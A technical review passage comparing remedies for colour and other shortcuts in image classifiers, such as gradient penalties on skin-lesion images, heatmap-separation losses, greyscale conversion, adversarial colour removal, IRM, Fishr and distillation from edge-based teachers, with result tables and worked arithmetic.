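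Let a useful feature U equal the label exactly, let a shortcut S have a correlation of 0.8 with U, and let both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, least squares puts a weight of 1 on U and 0 on S. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights changes these to 0.81 and 0.14. The penalty reduces the weight on the useful feature and makes the model use a shortcut it was not using before, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one.

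This example contradicts a proposition by Hong and colleagues that a squared-weight penalty never increases the weight of a shortcut. They prove shrinkage along certain combinations of features and then apply the result to each feature separately, which does not follow. In their own experiments, the penalty also increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut correlated with unidentified useful features.

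Penalising absolute weights instead of squared weights is no safer. If U and S are identical in the training data, any split of the total weight between them has the same penalty, including putting all of it on S.

In the experiments with artificial data, all the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the known features, because the model could rely on those features instead, which were penalised less or not at all. When the shortcut correlated with the unidentified features or directly with the label, only one method worked. It divides each feature's penalty by an estimate of how strongly the feature affects the label. The researchers had set that estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which in effect identified the shortcut in advance. SITAR also gives each coordinate its own penalty, but bases it on correlation with the label, which can be high for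 both useful features and shortcuts.

Hong and colleagues also tested digits whose colour matched the label perfectly in training and was reversed at test. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the area under the ROC curve by nearly 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditions were favourable because separate networks had already extracted the digit group and the colour as different features, and the digit-group feature was treated as known. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can use the word "not" as a shortcut. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on this shortcut but also made the predictions worse.

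## Gradient penalties on real images, and simpler remedies for colour

Rieger and colleagues also tested gradient penalties on photographs of skin lesions, where the shortcut got into the data by accident. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration's dataset has 21,654 images with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin near the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. A network that classifies every image with a patch as benign makes no errors on those images, but it would also classify a melanoma next to a patch as benign.

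Rieger and colleagues built the masks with a program that divided each image into segments of similar colour and picked out those that differed clearly from light skin. They then took a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet and trained only its final, fully connected layers, giving the two classes equal total weight.

### Results on skin lesions

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of malignant images the network correctly flags against the share of benign images it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score for calling an image malignant falls. The AUC equals the chance that a random malignant image scores higher than a random benign one. If two malignant images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The F1 score depends on a single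 cut-off and combines the share of flagged images that are malignant with the share of malignant images that are flagged.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

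CDEP, which penalises the patch's contribution as computed in the forward pass, did best, but only slightly better than deleting the patched images. Deletion removes about half of the benign images and still leaves more than four for every malignant one. It needs only a list of the patched images, not masks, and it makes training faster.

The scores do not show directly whether any of these networks classifies images without relying on patches. No malignant image has a patch, so the AUC on all images is an average of separate AUCs for benign images with and without patches. If half the benign images have patches, the AUC for those images is about 0.99 for the unpenalised network and 0.98 for the one trained without patches. Benign images with patches are evidently easy to classify even for a network that could not have learned the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues show heatmaps in which the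 patches matter less after training with CDEP. Pasting patches onto malignant images would be a more direct test, because the dataset has no such images.

The squared-gradient penalty made the network much worse. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but their comparison put the penalty at a disadvantage. Memory limits restricted them to 16 images per batch, they lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 because higher values produced invalid losses, and they could not search more widely for good settings. The penalty on expected gradients was too slow and needed too much memory to run.

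The patch lies in its own region, so the overlap between colour and shape cannot explain this failure. The corner square in DecoyMNIST also lies in its own region, and the same penalty reached 99% there. Dreyer and colleagues also got a modest gain from the penalty with a VGG-16 on skin lesions that had a hidden pattern. The poor result here may therefore be due more to the training conditions than to the penalty.

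### Smooth units and gradients on edges

One of those conditions could be the ReLU units in VGG-16. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) penalised the size of the loss gradient over all pixels to help the network withstand adversarial perturbations, tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with its usual ReLU units and again with GELU units, which have a similar curve without the sharp corner.

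With ReLU, the penalised network classified only 16.9% of unaltered images correctly, and 6.8% under attack. With GELU, the figures were 60.3% and 30.0%. Switching between ReLU and GELU made almost no difference to adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images instead of penalising gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that training on a gradient penalty requires following the slope of the gradient, which jumps in a ReLU network as units switch on or off. They also found that high learning rates early in training could make the penalised networks collapse, even with smooth units.

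Their penalty was strong and covered every pixel, while the skin-lesion penalty covered only the patches, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, the comparison suggests repeating the skin-lesion test with smooth units and a proper search before concluding that gradient penalties don't suit medical images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to control where the gradient lies instead of how large it is. They had noticed that networks robust to attack have large gradients along the edges in an image, whereas ordinary networks have them mostly in flat areas. Their edge regulariser rewards a high cosine similarity between the input gradient of a class score and an edge map,

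E = (gᵤ ∗ x)² + (gᵥ ∗ x)²

where gᵤ and gᵥ are small filters that respond to horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and ∗ slides them over the image x. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the regulariser puts no direct pressure on the size of the gradient.

The table gives results for a Swin transformer on ImageNet. The attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.

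| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |

Concentrating gradients on edges therefore gives about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by seven points. However, recolouring a digit from red to green changes two channels by up to 255 each, not 4, and the edges of a red digit are also red. A network can therefore detect colour even if all its gradients are on the outline. Whether the regulariser discourages this depends on the edge map. If all three channels share one map, a gradient that matches it is equal in red, green and blue, which the channel-variance penalty also encourages. If each channel has its own map, a red digit has edges only in red, and the regulariser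 does not push the three gradients to be equal.

Evidence from photographs suggests that robustness to attack and robustness to colour changes can conflict. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hues of ImageNet photographs, so that reds became greens or blues. An ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original colours to an average of 61.8% over ten rotations. The accuracy of an adversarially trained one fell from 66.0% to 50.6%, and it also lost more accuracy than the ordinary network on grey photographs.

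### Pairs of visual explanations

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compare two explanations of each image. They train one ResNet-50 to predict the label and a second to predict the confounder, which is the property that may act as a shortcut, such as colour or background. Each network produces a Grad-CAM heatmap, computed from the activation maps A₁, A₂, … of its last convolutional layer:

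heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

Here αₖ is the average derivative of the score with respect to the values in map k. The loss has a term for each network's predictions and a third that grows with the similarity of the two heatmaps. This third term penalises the label network for relying on the same parts of the image as the confounder network.

The derivatives stop at the last convolutional layer and do not reach the pixels. The program also treats each αₖ as a constant when it updates the weights, so it avoids the second derivatives that an input-gradient penalty needs.

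The table compares eX2L with four other methods by worst-group accuracy. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between training environments. DANN trains features that don't let a second network tell the environments apart, and GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The Spawrious benchmark consists of generated pictures of dogs, with breeds shown on different backgrounds at test than in training. The two eX2L rows are for versions that use different measures of the distance between heatmaps.

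| Method | Two-colour MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 23.7% | 39.6% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 64.6% | 84.4% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 35.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 85.4% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
| GroupDRO | 63.8% | 86.0% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 67.6% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 66.3% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 66.2% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 64.3% |

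On the first three datasets, most of the gain over ordinary training probably comes from balancing the batches. For eX2L and GroupDRO, every combination of label and confounder appeared equally often. With two-colour digits, this means colour agrees with the label half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. When Medina and colleagues drew batches at random instead, worst-group accuracy on validation digits was at most 23% for all eleven similarity measures they screened. With balanced batches, it was between 55% and 68%.

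The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained on balanced batches, which would show what the heatmaps add. Pal and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits with uninformative colour, and it reached 73.8% on reversed colours. Their network and protocol were different, but the result suggests that balancing alone may be a strong alternative.

The hard version of Spawrious provides better evidence for the heatmap penalty. Its test combinations do not occur in training, so no sampling scheme can balance them, and eX2L beat GroupDRO by 12 points. However, the result had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs. The full comparison includes five versions of eX2L, which scored from 38% to 66% on this benchmark. Picking the best of five favours eX2L somewhat over rivals that had one version each.

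Separating heatmaps makes more sense for backgrounds than for digit colour, since every inked pixel shows the colour. The label network could use the left half of a digit and the confounder network the right half, and both could still be detecting colour. Medina and colleagues describe a related difficulty on CelebA, where the label is hair colour, the confounder is gender, and hair helps predict both. The strict pixel-by-pixel measure did slightly worse there than cosine similarity, which tolerates some overlap.

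The method takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary network and needs a confounder label for every training image. Anyone who has those labels can also use them to balance the batches, which takes almost no extra time.

### Converting to grey and recolouring

Greyscale conversion requires knowing only that colour is irrelevant to the task. It does not slow training, although one has to convert every test image too. On two-colour MNIST, the network given only the original grey digits reached 73.0%, better than any method in the table above, though under a different protocol.

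Converted digits can keep a brightness shortcut, as Kehrenberg and colleagues pointed out. The usual formula for brightness is

grey = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

Standard greyscale conversion gives a pure red digit a peak value of 0.30 and a pure green digit a peak of 0.59, so the shortcut in two-colour MNIST would remain as a difference in brightness. Taking the plain average of the channels gives both digits a peak of 0.33, but a yellow digit would still have a peak of 0.67. If each digit is a single colour on black, dividing each converted image by its largest value cancels the colour and leaves the ink mask, up to a constant factor.

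There is no such exact correction for photographs. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of dogs and cats by whether the animal was bright or dark. They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on one pairing of animal and brightness and tested it on the opposite pairing.

| Training | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0% | 66.5% |
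| Greyscale, in training and at test | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial removal of colour | 90.3% | 87.3% |

Converting the photographs to greyscale helped, but it did not remove the part of the shortcut that relied on brightness, because a black cat is still dark in a grey photograph.

Random recolouring keeps the colours but makes them useless for predicting the label. Each digit image gets a new randomly drawn colour vector every time it enters a batch. Like converting to greyscale, this requires knowing that colour is irrelevant. It also requires a way to change the colour without changing anything else, which the ink mask makes simple for digits. Recolouring adds very little computation to each training step.

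Elavarthi and colleagues' network reached 99% on recoloured digits when trained with random channels. For photographs, one can rotate hues or swap channels, and Singh and colleagues found that swaps worked well. Unlike greyscale, both methods keep most of the contrast between differently coloured areas. However, rotating hues doesn't change how vivid a colour is and barely changes its brightness. Removing the shortcut from the dogs and cats would also require varying the animals' brightness.

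### Removing colour from the features

The third row of the table shows the method that Kim and colleagues proposed, which keeps the image as it is and tries to remove colour inside the network. It uses three networks:

1. A feature network f turns the image into a set of features.
2. A label network g predicts the class from those features.
3. A colour network h tries to predict the image's colours from the same features. Its targets come from a copy of the image at a quarter of the resolution, with each channel rounded to eight levels, so nobody has to label the colours.

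The colour network is trained to predict colour from the features as accurately as possible. The feature network is trained to improve the label network's predictions and to make the colour network's predictions uncertain or wrong. If this succeeds, the features contain little information about colour, and the label network has to use other information.

On coloured digits, Kim and colleagues report that the method beat ordinary training however strongly colour was linked to the digit. It performed about as well as a network trained and tested on greyscale digits, and slightly better in most cases. On the dogs and cats it was clearly better than greyscale, probably because the colour network also predicts how dark the pixels are, so the feature network has to remove brightness information too. The method requires knowing that colour is the problem, and training needs an additional network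 and two more loss weights to tune.

Removing colour information from a network's features conflicts with classifying digits when colour and label are strongly correlated. Suppose that ten equally common digits each have their own fixed colour. Features that identify the digit then also identify its colour, so they contain log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of colour information even if the network never used colour. A penalty strong enough to remove that information would also remove the information that identifies the digit. Kim and colleagues varied the colours within each class, which reduces the conflict but does not eliminate it.

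It is also hard to know when the removal has worked. If the colour network fails at the end of training, the colour may be gone, as Kim and colleagues believe, or that network may just be unable to detect it. Training a new colour classifier on the finished features would be a better check. Galstyan and colleagues used a loss term with a similar purpose and got 34% or 96% on swapped colours, depending on which saved network they kept.

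The results were weaker on photographs of faces, where age served as the shortcut for gender. When the training set contained only young women and older men, the method raised accuracy on older women and young men from 59.9% to 68.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that age and gender affect some of the same features of a face, so removing evidence of one also removes evidence of the other.

### Training across environments

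Invariant risk minimization and Fishr can be used without knowing that the shortcut is colour. Both require at least two training environments in which the shortcut predicts the label with different reliability, and a record of which environment each image comes from. The two training sets of two-colour MNIST meet these requirements. Colour matches 80% of the labels in one set and 90% in the other, while shape matches 75% in both.

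IRM aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Its practical form multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to w. If the derivative is not zero, scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce that environment's loss.

The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from a paper. Take a classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident. Its output is +1.73 for one colour and −1.73 for the other. Where colour agrees with a share p of the labels, the derivative is

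1.73 × (0.85 − p)

The derivative is 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, so lower confidence would reduce the loss in the first and higher confidence would reduce it in the second. A classifier that uses only shape and is 75% confident has a derivative of zero in both. The average penalty is therefore 0.0075 for the colour classifier and zero for the shape classifier. But the colour classifier's prediction loss is lower by 0.14, so the penalty needs a weight of about 19 relative to the prediction loss before the shape classifier has the lower total loss. This fits with the large weights that researchers use in practice. Medina and colleagues list a default of 100 for IRM and searched up to 100,000.

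Ramé and colleagues compare environments through the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, often only the weights of the final classifier to save time and memory. For each environment e, Fishr computes how much these gradients vary from image to image, which gives a list of variances vₑ, one per weight. The penalty is

Ω = average over environments of ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

where v̄ is the mean of the lists. In the same example, let the final classifier have a single weight on colour. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.15 for an image whose colour agrees with the label and +0.85 for one whose colour does not. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 in the first environment and 0.09 in the second. For a weight on shape, the variance is 0.19 in both. Reducing Ω thus pushes the network away from colour.

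If colour predicts the label equally well in every environment, all these differences vanish and neither method has a signal to use. This happens in ten-colour MNIST, where colour predicts the label perfectly throughout training.

IRM has had mixed results. In the comparison by Medina and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on two-colour digits from 33.0% to 65.1%, but on the hard version of Spawrious its worst-group accuracy was almost 20 points below that of ordinary training. Ramé and colleagues write that IRM has no guarantee of working on nonlinear data and has failed to beat ordinary training when researchers could not tune it freely. They report that Fishr was the only method they compared that beat ordinary training on all five collections of real images in the DomainBed benchmark. An epoch with IRM took Medina and colleagues as long as an ordinary one. The main difficulty is finding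 data from suitable environments.

### Learning from edge-based models

A network can also learn from another network that has never seen colour. In distillation, a student network trains to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher. Kihara and colleagues used a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness at each pixel and therefore responds mainly to edges. The recordings show ImageNet photographs displayed on a monitor, so each has a matching colour photograph for the student. The student's loss is

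(1 − α) · prediction loss + α · T² · difference from the teacher

with α = 0.2. T = 3 is a temperature that softens both sets of probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible.

Kihara and colleagues also trained a student with α = 1, which never used the true labels. They trained another student whose teacher had learned from Canny edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that standard software can compute from any photograph. For comparison, the last row shows a network trained on ImageNet photographs and copies of them repainted in other styles.

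| Training of a ResNet-34 | Original colours | Rotated hues, average | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Event-camera teacher, no true labels | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Canny edge teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 65.1% |
| Repainted photographs | 72.2% | 62.3% | 62.5% |

The student without true labels hardly reacts to colour changes, but its accuracy is too low to be useful. The other two students gain two to four points on changed colours and lose three to four on the original ones. For colour alone, the Canny teacher is the better choice because it scores slightly higher in all three columns and needs no special camera. The event-camera teacher had other advantages, such as better resistance to fine-grained noise. With longer and stronger training, its gain on rotated hues shrank to 1.8 points, while the loss on original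 colours grew to 5.1.

Each distillation run took about 1.5 days on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 0.6 days for ordinary training. The Canny teacher also needs its own training run. Users have to know in advance that edges are enough for the task, but they don't have to label the shortcut.

These experiments did not use coloured digits, and the method may not remove a perfect colour shortcut. If every 3 in the training set is blue, the teacher classifies the outlines of the blue digits as 3s, and a student can reproduce most of that output from colour alone. Only the small differences between the teacher's outputs for different 3s would require the student to use shape. Giving the classifier the edge map instead of the colour image would remove the shortcut.

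### When colour is evidence

For digits, few remedies work better than converting the images to greyscale and correcting their brightness. Colour is irrelevant to which numeral someone wrote, the conversion is exact, and the classifier cannot learn colour from an image that has none. Penalties and adversarial networks are meant to achieve the same result, but they take more work and are less certain to succeed. Greyscale is also reasonable for faces, where Bhatta and colleagues found that it did not reduce the accuracy of their deepest network.

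Removing colour is unsuitable when the label depends on it, as with the ripeness of fruit. A ripe tomato with the colour (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and an unripe one with the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) have brightness values of 0.37 and 0.36 by the usual formula. They look practically the same in a grey photograph, and training cannot recover the difference. Random hue rotation is no better, since it would produce green and blue tomatoes labelled "ripe". Adversarial removal would also train the classifier to discard the colour information it needs.

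Colour in tissue slides can be both useful evidence and a shortcut. A common pair of dyes turns cell nuclei blue-purple and the material around them pink, and this contrast helps pathologists recognise a tumour. The shades also differ between hospitals, as in Camelyon17, and can become a shortcut if one hospital supplies more tumour slides than another. Converting the slides to greyscale only partly removes the difference between hospitals, because some slides are also darker, and it can make a dense pink area look like a pale purple one. Small random changes to the tint of the whole slide are more suitable, because they cover the variation between laboratories and keep nuclei distinguishable from their surroundings. Training across environments is another option if slides from several hospitals are available.

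Greyscale would also be a poor choice for the skin lesions. Uneven colour is a sign doctors look for in melanoma, and the outline of a patch would still be visible in grey. Deleting the patched images removes the shortcut and leaves the colour of the lesions intact.
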